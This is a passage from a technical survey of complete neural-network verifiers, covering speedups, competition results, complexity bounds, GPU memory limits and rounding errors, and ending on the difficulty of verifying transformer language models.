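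The last is the average of (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ² over the samples, where gᵢ is the rate at which the lead changes with input i. Its value is 1 if only one input matters and 1,000 if 1,000 inputs matter equally.

The fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the effective gradient dimension was small. If the result is sensitive to only a few inputs, a verifier can often settle the query despite many unstable neurons. Seven of the convolutional queries, each proved by at most two of the five verifiers, had effective gradient dimensions above 1,000. Loose bounds can also cause timeouts by themselves. In one family, all sampled inputs showed the same linear behaviour and almost no sensitivity, but the verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser.

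Difficulty also varies with the verifier. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers. At least one of the three GPU tools decided 2,308 of 2,500 queries about MNIST networks with ReLUs, but only 948 were decided by all three. Verifiers also differed on 14 of the queries by Troxell and colleagues, which pair up unstable neurons so that at least one of each pair is always active. PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, two.

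Among the simple measures of size, the number of unstable neurons is the best predictor of difficulty, and ReluSplitter provides the clearest evidence that it affects running time directly, but it is still a rough guide. Across the eight networks in Tjeng and colleagues' results table, the rank correlation with mean running time is about 0.3 for unstable ReLUs and zero for total ReLUs, and eight networks are too few to make much of the difference. Two of those networks had about 300 unstable ReLUs each, but the verifier left 16% of the queries undecided on one and 0.01% on the other. A better estimate would also account for how many inputs matter and how loose the first bounds are. Troxell and colleagues do not claim that even their five measures together explain running time.

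## How much faster have exact verifiers become?

A new method can speed up a verifier by reducing the number of cases or the time each one takes. Together, these two kinds of improvement have cut the time for queries on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks from hours in 2017 to seconds now. The gains have been much smaller on large image classifiers, for which comparable results go back only to 2021.

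### The reported speedups

The largest reported speedups come from Tjeng and colleagues (2017) and from β-CROWN (Wang and colleagues, 2021). The last two rows of the table come from *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), which describes the newest addition to α,β-CROWN.

| Method | Baseline | Test | Hardware | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming with tight bounds (2017) | Reluplex | Digit classifiers with 40 and 60 hidden ReLUs | CPU for both | 100 to 1,000 times faster |
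| β-CROWN (2021) | Branch-and-bound with linear programs | Robustness of image classifiers | GPU against CPU | Up to 1,000 times faster |
| Clip-and-Verify (2025) | α,β-CROWN without clipping | 40 Lyapunov queries, 100-second limit | Possibly different | 1.4 times faster |
| The solver inside Clip-and-Verify | Gurobi, stopped after ten steps | One round of tightening bounds | GPU for the new solver | About 880 times faster |

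Before β-CROWN, many branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which could take seconds even on a digit classifier. Linear bound propagation needs little more than multiplication and addition, which a GPU can do for thousands of cases at once. But earlier versions could not make full use of the splits. In the case z ≥ 0, for example, the bound still had to hold for inputs that make z negative. β-CROWN adds a term to the bound for each split, weighted by a number β that is at least zero. Every such β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust β to tighten the bound without risking a false proof.

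GCP-CROWN (2022) added cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that involve several neurons at once. The usual bounds treat each ReLU separately and so allow combinations of values that no input can produce. A cutting plane excludes some of these combinations. GCP-CROWN can take its cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver, while BICCOS (2024) derives them from cases it has already proved. Suppose a verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. If a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the constraint

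a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1

rules out exactly this combination. If the proof turns out not to need neuron 3, the constraint becomes a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, which also rules out cases the verifier has not yet examined.

### Shrinking the region in each case

Clip-and-Verify reuses linear bounds that verifiers used to discard, because a bound too loose to prove a whole case may still prove part of it.

Suppose a network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, the property requires a positive output, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is a linear lower bound on that output. A counterexample could exist only where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5. Since neither input can be negative, both must be at most 0.5 there, so the verifier can shrink the input box to a quarter of its area before splitting further. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It needs only a short formula for each input, and the smaller box tightens the bounds on every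 neuron.

The part that remains unproved is a triangle that fills only half of the smaller box, and complete clipping works with the triangle itself. Suppose a neuron's input is z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6. The neuron is unstable in the smaller box, where z ranges from −0.6 to 0.4, but inactive in the triangle, where z is at most −0.1, so the verifier never has to split it.

To find such a limit, the verifier has to minimise a linear function a·x + c over a box, subject to a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0. Solved directly, this is a linear program with one variable per input. It has the same answer as maximising a function of a single number β ≥ 0:

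D(β) = (a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh

Here x̂ is the centre of the box and εⱼ is half its width along input j. D is piecewise linear, so its maximum is either at β = 0 or at a point where some aⱼ + βgⱼ equals zero. The verifier can find it by sorting these points. In the example, minimising −z over the original box gives D(β) = 1.5β − 1.4 up to β = 1 and 0.6 − 0.5β after that. The maximum is 0.1, at β = 1, which confirms that z is at most −0.1.

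This shortcut produced the 880-fold speedup in the table. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, at similar accuracy. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one β at a time. The splits add further constraints, because the condition z ≥ 0 also limits the possible inputs.

Verifiers had mostly avoided updating the bounds on hidden neurons during the search because recomputing them was too slow. On one network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per case. Keeping the old linear formulas and evaluating them over the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

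### Fewer cases do not always mean less time

Zhou and colleagues counted cases and measured total running times on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN handles by splitting the input region. In the table, "relaxed" includes reordering the steps so that the verifier splits a box before clipping each half. "Complete" adds complete clipping to this.

| Version | Lyapunov | ACAS Xu | NN4Sys |
|---|---|---|---|
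| No clipping | 142.3M cases, 115 s | 7.2M cases, 281 s | 4.4M cases, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed | 66.4M cases, 98 s | 2.6M cases, 150 s | 2.3M cases, 1,166 s |
| Complete | 5.3M cases, 84 s | 1.5M cases, 169 s | 2.1M cases, 2,846 s |

On the Lyapunov benchmark, clipping cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142,293,985 to 5,334,421, but cut the time by only 27%, from 115.27 to 84.30 seconds. The average time per case therefore rose about 20-fold, from 0.8 to 16 millionths of a second. Complete clipping does extra work in every case, and each query also takes some fixed time regardless of the number of cases. The 40 queries averaged less than three seconds each even without clipping, so this fixed time may have been a large part of the total.

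Removing more cases can even increase the running time, as it did on the other two benchmarks. Complete clipping left the fewest cases on ACAS Xu but was slower than relaxed clipping. On NN4Sys, it removed another 7% of the cases and took 2.4 times as long.

The times in the row without clipping may come from different hardware, because Zhou and colleagues mark that row with the symbol they use for results from the 2024 competition report. This would affect the drop from 115 to 84 seconds, but not the comparison between relaxed and complete clipping.

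Clipping saved far more time on harder problems than on the easier Lyapunov queries, where the speedup was 1.4-fold. Zhou and colleagues also tested three control tasks with a limit of three days each. According to their conference slides, the task of balancing a pole on a cart took 1,602 seconds to verify without clipping and 142 with complete clipping. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN ran out of time without clipping, finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and finished in 22 hours with complete clipping. The 22-hour run still went through 1.1 billion cases. A version of the drone task with a larger region was possible only with complete clipping, in 29 hours, so clipping extended what the verifier could decide as well as making it faster.

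### Why the factors cannot be multiplied

The first two factors in the table of speedups can't be multiplied to get the total speedup from 2017 to 2021. Their product is between 100,000 and a million, but the second factor doesn't use the faster verifier from the first as its baseline. Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with Reluplex, while Wang and colleagues compared theirs with a different kind of verifier, on different networks. The second factor also includes the switch from CPUs to GPUs.

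Time limits also distort speedup factors. If the older tool times out after an hour, nobody knows how much longer it would have needed. Leaving out unfinished queries can make a better tool look slower, because the harder queries it finishes raise its average time.

Two techniques may also remove the same cases, so their gains can overlap. Zhou and colleagues' results for several generations of α,β-CROWN's methods give an idea of how the gains combine. They ran β-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify on the same hardware, but don't say whether they did the same for GCP-CROWN. The table gives the number of proofs, with the mean time per proof in brackets. The last column is the number of queries with no known counterexample.

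| Benchmark (time limit) | β-CROWN, 2021 | GCP-CROWN, 2022 | BICCOS, 2024 | BICCOS with clipping, 2025 | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval22, convolutional | 20 (29 s) | 25 (64 s) | 25 (32 s) | 27 (46 s) | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, residual (300 s) | 60 (9 s) | 63 (18 s) | 63 (17 s) | 64 (12 s) | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 s) | 119 (8 s) | – | 121 (9 s) | 131 (8 s) | 168 |
| TinyImageNet (100 s) | 135 (9 s) | – | 138 (10 s) | 144 (10 s) | 157 |

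On the CIFAR-10 residual networks, β-CROWN alone produced 60 proofs. Adding either BICCOS or clipping produced three more, and adding both produced four more. On CIFAR-100, BICCOS added two proofs, clipping added seven, and the two together added 12. A method's gain when used alone therefore does not predict how much it will add to another method.

This table is also the best evidence on how much the algorithms alone have improved since 2021. On CIFAR-100, they raised the number of proofs by 10% and reduced the number of open queries from 49 to 37. On TinyImageNet, the proofs rose by 7% and the open queries fell from 22 to 13. These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of 1,000. This is partly because extra speed leads to few extra proofs when the number of cases grows exponentially. If each further split doubles the number of cases, a verifier that is 1,000 times faster can handle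 only about ten more splits in the same time.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties have not changed since Reluplex, so they allow a fairer comparison over a longer period. Reluplex took about ten days in total on its queries. The 2025 and 2026 competitions allowed 116 seconds per query, and in 2026 three tools decided every query within that limit.

The table compares Reluplex with two of the 2026 tools on four properties that each concern a single network. Vibecheck used a GPU, while nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors without one. The 2026 times come from Ladner and colleagues, who list the queries by number. The pattern of answers is consistent with the queries being ordered by property.

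| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | nnenum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | 5.4 hours | 5.9 s | 7.1 s |
| 6. Intruder far away | 50 hours | 8.4 s | 36.4 s |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advice "weak right" | 28 hours | 4.8 s | 20.0 s |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network | 5.5 hours | 4.6 s | 2.6 s |

Vibecheck was between 3,300 and 21,000 times faster than Reluplex on these queries. The 2026 times exclude startup, which took 1.7 seconds for Vibecheck and 0.9 for nnenum. Reluplex could not finish property 7, but α,β-CROWN disproved it in 0.4 seconds by finding a counterexample. Property 1 took Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours per network. PyRAT now proves it for each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds.

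The nnenum results help to roughly separate gains from hardware and gains from algorithms. nnenum ran without a GPU and was about 2,700 to 7,600 times faster than Reluplex. Its 64 processors would account for a factor of at most 64, even if nnenum kept them all fully busy and Reluplex used only one. That leaves a factor of about 40 to 120 for better algorithms and faster individual processors. The branch-and-bound method of Bunel and colleagues beat Reluplex on identical hardware, which also suggests that better algorithms contributed.

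Most of the improvement on ACAS Xu came early. Zhou and colleagues cite results from the 2021 competition in which nnenum proved the property in all 139 queries where it holds, taking 213 seconds in total. Four years later, Clip-and-Verify's best total for the same number of proofs was 150 seconds. ACAS Xu has therefore been too easy to be a good measure of progress since about 2021.

### CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet since 2024

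The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are a better test of recent progress because even the best tools cannot resolve some of their queries. Each benchmark has kept the same networks, number of queries (200) and time limit (100 seconds) since 2024. The table combines competition results with Zhou and colleagues' own runs on the 2024 edition, and includes only proofs.

| Year of method | Tool | Where it ran | CIFAR-100 proofs | TinyImageNet proofs |
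|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | PyRAT | Competition | 68 | 49 |
| 2024 | BICCOS | Zhou and colleagues' hardware | 121 | 138 |
| 2025 | BICCOS with clipping | Zhou and colleagues' hardware | 131 | 144 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | Competition | 88 | 75 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | Competition | 127 | 139 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | Competition | 125 | 139 |

α,β-CROWN, which has included clipping since 2025, proved slightly fewer properties in the 2026 competition than in its developers' tests the year before. This does not mean that it became worse. The hardware may differ, and so may the images, because a random seed determines the selection. With 200 queries and a success rate of about 65%, chance alone would typically shift the result by about seven proofs. A difference of four or five is too small to interpret in either direction.

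The vision transformers show the same plateau. Zhou and colleagues report that clipping raised the share of proved queries from 59% to 61% and cut the mean time per proof from 22 to 11 seconds. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 61.5%.

PyRAT improved more, by 20 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 26 on TinyImageNet, though it is still well behind the leaders. Some of the improvement may be due to hardware. The competition offered the same three machines in 2025 and 2026, but according to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT used the one without a GPU in 2025. It switched to a GPU machine in 2026.

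The overall competition results cannot fill the gaps in this record. α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 regular-track queries in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026, but that track also grew from 16 to 24 benchmarks. Scores cannot be compared across years either, because they are relative to each year's best tool. Ladner and colleagues still list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year as an idea for future competitions.

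### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, is the work of Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak describes the process in a blog post from July 2026, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding". ("Vibe coding" means telling an AI what a program should do and letting it write the code.)

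In the regular track, Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and in the extended track 574 to 600. Vibecheck came this close in only two months, while α,β-CROWN builds on a series of papers that began in 2018. But most of Vibecheck's methods were already established, including mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's way of choosing the slopes of linear bounds. Its developers describe only the GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

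Vibecheck matched but did not extend the existing limit on proofs. It did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN in any of the 30 benchmarks, and it proved fewer in several of the hardest, including VGG-16, CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers. Its speed relative to α,β-CROWN varied. On one certified-training query it took 75 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 181, while on another it took 70 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 15.

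Vibecheck did settle at least one query that no other tool could, finding a counterexample for an image classifier in the certified-training benchmark in 4.2 seconds. Each network's queries seem to run from easiest to hardest, and this was the last of the ten for its network. It was therefore probably one on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds when Kaulen built the benchmark.

Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers in the regular track, even though an AI wrote most of it. It scored highest on SoundnessBench because α,β-CROWN was penalized for one wrong or unsupported answer.

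## What prevents the same methods from handling larger networks?

Since 2021, better algorithms have raised the number of proofs on the CIFAR-100 networks by only about 10%. The main obstacle is the growth in the number of cases, and complexity theory explains why no known method avoids it on every query. GPU memory also limits how many cases a verifier can bound at once. Rounding errors don't stop a verifier from finishing, but they weaken what its answer guarantees about the network as it runs.

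### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz and colleagues showed in the Reluplex paper that ReLU verification is NP-complete, by turning any 3-SAT formula into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three terms, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT (one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the input size) would give one for every other problem with easily checked solutions.

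Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the same idea for SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs. The following construction has exactly that size:

- Each input is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true).
- For the clause "a or b or not c", let s = a + b + (1 − c). The neuron ReLU(1 − s) outputs 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if at least one is true.
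- The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these clause neurons.
- For each variable x, two more neurons compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y₂ is the sum of these values.

The inputs with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 are exactly the solutions to the formula, so the property "no input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0" holds if and only if the formula has no solution. The condition on y₂ is necessary because setting every variable to ½ makes s equal to 1.5 in every clause, which gives y₁ ≥ 1 for any formula, even one with no solution.

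A verifier that was fast on every query would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula. The networks don't have to be large, since the benchmark's formulas have at most 100 variables and 500 clauses, which gives at most 700 hidden neurons, of which 600 would be unstable in the construction above. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, for any input region that isn't completely flat.

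NP-completeness describes the worst case and sets no limit on the size of network that can be verified. It doesn't rule out a verifier proving all 18 VGG-16 queries, and it doesn't predict which queries about a trained network will be hard.

### Why few inputs help

The construction needs one input for each variable, so it produces hard queries only when the number of inputs can grow. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry proved that when the number of inputs is fixed, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer, or a two-level lattice (TLL) network, grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

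Their argument counts regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. With n neurons and d inputs, these boundaries cut the input space into at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For fixed d, this grows like nᵈ. Within a region no neuron changes state, so the network is linear there and a linear program can settle the property. The algorithm visits every region in turn.

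With 1,000 neurons and two inputs, there can be at most 500,501 regions, so almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of neuron states never occur. The limit rises to about 8 × 10¹² regions with five inputs and about 3 × 10²³ with ten.

In a TLL network, the boundaries between regions lie where two of its linear functions are equal, because the function that gives the smallest or largest value can change only there. The largest networks in the benchmark have 64 linear functions, which form 2,016 pairs. In two dimensions, these pairs produce at most about two million regions, which is manageable regardless of the size of the network's file.

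For ordinary deep networks the result is less helpful. Each layer can cut the regions of the previous layer again, which multiplies the limit on their number. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, this gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. That is far below 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but still too many to list one by one. Competition tools settle these queries in seconds because good bounds let them handle huge numbers of regions together. Ferlez and Shoukry also warn that rewriting a deep network as a TLL network can make it exponentially larger, which would cancel the advantage.

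Froese and coauthors concluded in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that listing the regions by brute force is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the number of inputs, but that conclusion relied on an assumption that turned out to be false a year later. They had seen no general way to handle many inputs much better in practice, unless the network has a very specific structure that keeps the number of regions small.

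### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

The assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which only rules out polynomial-time algorithms.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

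(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

for n variables and m clauses, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no constant c can work. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another algorithm of this kind, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

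Lower bounds for verification that depend on the hypothesis are no longer supported. Froese and coauthors had used it to rule out an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of inputs d, such as one that takes time n^√d instead of nᵈ. One may exist, though nobody has found one for verification. Their work still gives some evidence against an algorithm whose exponent doesn't grow with d at all, because such an algorithm would also give a much faster way to find groups of k mutually connected points in a graph. Nobody has found a speedup like this for that problem, and the new 3-SAT algorithms don't provide one.

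Exact verification is NP-complete, with hardness proved by a reduction from 3-SAT. No polynomial-time verifier is known, but none has been ruled out, because whether P equals NP is still an open question.

A faster 3-SAT algorithm would not make verification faster either, because a verifier would have to translate the network's arithmetic into logic to use it. Even at 100 logical variables per multiplication, the 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network would need 1.3 million variables, whereas a verifier that splits neurons has only 300 ReLUs to consider.

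The new algorithms don't help at realistic sizes. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), working from OpenAI's paper, that the version with the best bound does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical 3-SAT solvers. When such a solver reaches a dead end, it records the combination of choices responsible and never tries it again. NeuralSAT already applies this idea to combinations of neuron states.

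### What fills a GPU's memory

Linear bound propagation needs much more memory than running the network, because the GPU has to hold the coefficients of the linear bounds as well as the weights. When a verifier bounds every neuron in a layer of width h in terms of an earlier layer of the same width, it needs an h × h matrix of coefficients, as large as the weight matrix between two such layers. It may hold several of these coefficient matrices in memory at once.

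Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a rough formula for the peak. A network with d layers of width h needs space for about

(d + C) · h²

numbers on one GPU, where C is the number of coefficient tables held at the same time. They tried two ways of spreading this over several GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the coefficients among GPUs, so each of P GPUs needs about (d + C) · h²/P memory. This nearly halved peak memory on the billion-weight network described earlier. But computing exact linear bounds for neurons inside a divided block would require constant communication between the GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic there instead, which made the bounds useless on a six-layer digit classifier.

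Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. Just before a layer's turn, each GPU collects the full weight table for that layer, and afterwards it deletes the parts it doesn't own. The calculation itself is unchanged, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The peak per GPU is about

h² · (d/P + 1 + C),

where the 1 stands for the one complete weight table in use. The coefficients stay whole on every GPU, which limits the possible savings. For a four-layer network with C = 4, the formula predicts a saving of 12.5% with two GPUs and never more than 37.5%, however many GPUs are added.

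| Width and layers | Peak, one GPU | Peak per GPU, two GPUs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, four layers | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 8,192, four layers | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 4,096, eight layers | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

The measured memory savings are larger than predicted, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute to overheads missing from the formula. At a width of 8,192 and four bytes per number, four weight tables take about 1.1 gigabytes. Adding four coefficient tables brings the prediction to 2.1 gigabytes, but the measured peak was 14.8. The formula is therefore a guide to how memory use changes with the number of GPUs and shouldn't be used to predict whether a network will fit. At widths of 1,024 and below, the savings were negligible.

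A third common technique, which places different layers on different GPUs, doesn't suit this kind of verification. The verifier has to propagate each bound back through all the layers, so the GPUs would spend most of their time sending weights to one another.

### Memory during branch-and-bound

These savings apply to computing bounds once, without splitting. When the search begins, slope variables take up most of the memory. α,β-CROWN tightens the bound by adjusting the slope of the lower line for each unstable ReLU, and the best slope differs between cases and between output conditions. The number of slope variables therefore grows with the product of the number of neurons, the number of cases in a batch, and the number of output conditions.

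Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a six-layer digit classifier whose weights take up 1.5 megabytes. Processing 512 cases at a time took 212 megabytes, and 4,096 at a time took 1,537, almost all of it for slopes. Each extra case added about 0.37 megabytes, a quarter of the size of the network. Splitting the weights between two GPUs saved no memory and added about 4 megabytes of overhead.

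Other architectures gave similar results. On the larger CIFAR-100 network, the weights took about 95 megabytes and the slopes took more than 4 gigabytes. A vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte to examine 78 cases.

Early measurements had suggested the opposite, that dividing the weights gave a 27-fold advantage. Vorobyov and Ilyushin traced this to unequal workloads. On a single GPU, α,β-CROWN automatically enlarged its batches and discarded some cases partway through a round, but both features were switched off in the two-GPU version to keep the GPUs synchronized. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin forced both versions to process the same cases, the advantage disappeared.

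A verifier that runs short of memory can usually continue with smaller batches, so the shortage mostly just slows it down. At 0.37 megabytes per case, a 24-gigabyte GPU could hold about 65,000 cases of the small digit classifier. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, and storing one slope for each would take 54 megabytes per case and output condition. If a query compared the correct label with all 999 others at once, each case would take 54 gigabytes. Verifiers can reduce memory use by comparing labels in groups and storing slopes only for unstable neurons, but they then lose much of the parallelism that makes GPUs fast.

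Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the most important next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs, and they have so far tested only two GPUs. Giving each GPU its own share of the cases would also divide the slopes, since each case has its own. Researchers have tried this for speed, but every GPU must then hold all the weights. Neither approach changes how the number of cases grows with each split, so doubling the number of GPUs may allow only one more split.

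### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because that network rounds. The verifier usually rounds too, so a lower bound it computes as slightly positive may actually be slightly negative.

Suppose two labels have scores near 10, and the correct label's score is always higher by at least 10⁻⁷. The robustness property then holds in real arithmetic. But neighbouring single-precision numbers near 10 are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so when the network is run, it may give both labels the same score or give the wrong one a higher score, depending on the processor.

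The competition ran into this problem in 2025, when the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property in the organisers' own environment, and the other also accepted near misses of up to 10⁻⁶. Andrew Wu, one of the organisers, told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025) that only fifth and sixth place in the ranking changed. The choice of rule had a much larger effect on the number of answers counted as wrong.

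| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total number of errors for 2025 rises from 62 to 495. The drop in each tool's number of proofs shows that all 433 additional errors had counted as valid proofs under the stricter rule. Most came from SobolBox, which only samples outputs, but 51 came from four other tools.

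Many of the 433 may still be correct proofs. If a property requires a positive output and the true minimum is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the property holds. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input that produces this minimum also counts as a counterexample. A proof of the exact property and a counterexample accepted under the tolerance can therefore both be correct.

The 2026 rule that only an exact counterexample can overturn a proof removes most of this ambiguity. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed region, but its output can miss the violation by up to 10⁻⁴ and still earn full points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their check of each counterexample also involves rounding. Their fixed software environment makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts would be the same on other hardware.

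The 2026 column leaves out tools that did not compete in 2025, including Agate, an unfinished tool that had the largest count, 955. Rounding is unlikely to explain most of the 2026 errors, since a near miss no longer counts against a proof. Software bugs and missing counterexample files are more likely causes, but the organisers don't publish a breakdown. The two years also used different benchmarks, so NeuralSAT's increase from 5 to 94 doesn't show that it became less reliable.

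### Do the errors grow with the network?

In theory, rounding errors can grow with network size. Adding n products in single precision can produce an error of up to about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸, relative to the combined size of the terms. This is about 0.005% for a neuron with 784 inputs and about 0.15% for one with 25,088 inputs, as in the widest layer of VGG-16. Later layers can then amplify the error. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel out. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a calculation between two GPUs using the same method, the bounds for networks with 256 neurons per layer changed by less than 10⁻⁷.

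Whether such an error matters depends on how close the query is to changing its answer. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and PyRAT's developers say their bounds account for floating-point error. But rounding this way loosens the bounds slightly at every step, and the protection covers the deployed network only if the verifier also allows for that network's rounding.

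The competition results can't show whether wrong answers become more common as networks grow, because the organisers don't report errors by network size. The errors that can be traced to a benchmark mostly involve small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu and SAT ReLU. This is weak evidence that tools make fewer errors on large networks, because an error on a query that only one tool answers, such as the last two VGG-16 queries, would probably go unnoticed.

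## How far are frontier language models from what can be decided?

No complete verifier is known to have decided a safety property of a frontier language model. The closest results are for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and most of them come from incomplete methods. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16, so size alone does not explain the gap.

### The gap in parameters

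Leading laboratories seldom disclose their models' sizes, so the best comparison is with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in 2026, has about a trillion parameters. The table divides a trillion by the sizes of three networks from the 2026 competition. The ratios would be proportionally higher for a larger model.

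| Network | Parameters | What α,β-CROWN achieved | A trillion is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | All 18 queries, most of them easy | 7,200 |
| Larger CIFAR-100 network | 3.8 million | 80% of hard robustness queries on the benchmark's two networks | 260,000 |
| Larger vision transformer | 76,000 | 62% of queries on the benchmark's two networks | 13 million |

The ratios differ so much because the three benchmarks measure different things. Most of the VGG-16 queries are easy, probably because little of the input changes, whereas every pixel may change in the CIFAR-100 queries. The vision transformers add attention, which is hard to bound even in a tiny network. Their ratio is the most relevant to a hard property of a language model.

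These ratios do not measure how much faster verifiers would have to be, because the difficulty of verification does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Counting only these lowers the ratios to about 230, 8,400 and 420,000. But the model selects which groups of parameters to use for each token, and verifiers handle such selection badly, as they do in the database indexes of NN4Sys.

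### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention computes three new lists for every token i, written qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ. Its output for token i is

Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ, with pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) and sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of qᵢ. The step from the scores s to the weights p is softmax. Because q, k and v all depend on the input, attention multiplies varying numbers by each other twice, first to get the scores and again to get the output.

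In GPT-2, d is 64. Suppose a verifier can show only that every number in q and k lies between −1 and 1. Each of the 64 products then lies between −1 and 1, and the score lies between −8 and 8. With two tokens, the weight on the first could be anything from about one ten-millionth to almost 1, so the bound is useless. If every number lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the score stays within 0.08 of zero and the weight lies between 0.46 and 0.54. This is one reason proofs about transformers tend to cover only very small changes.

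Researchers have found tighter bounds for the individual steps. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the products. When each score has its own known range, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) treats the softmax step exactly.

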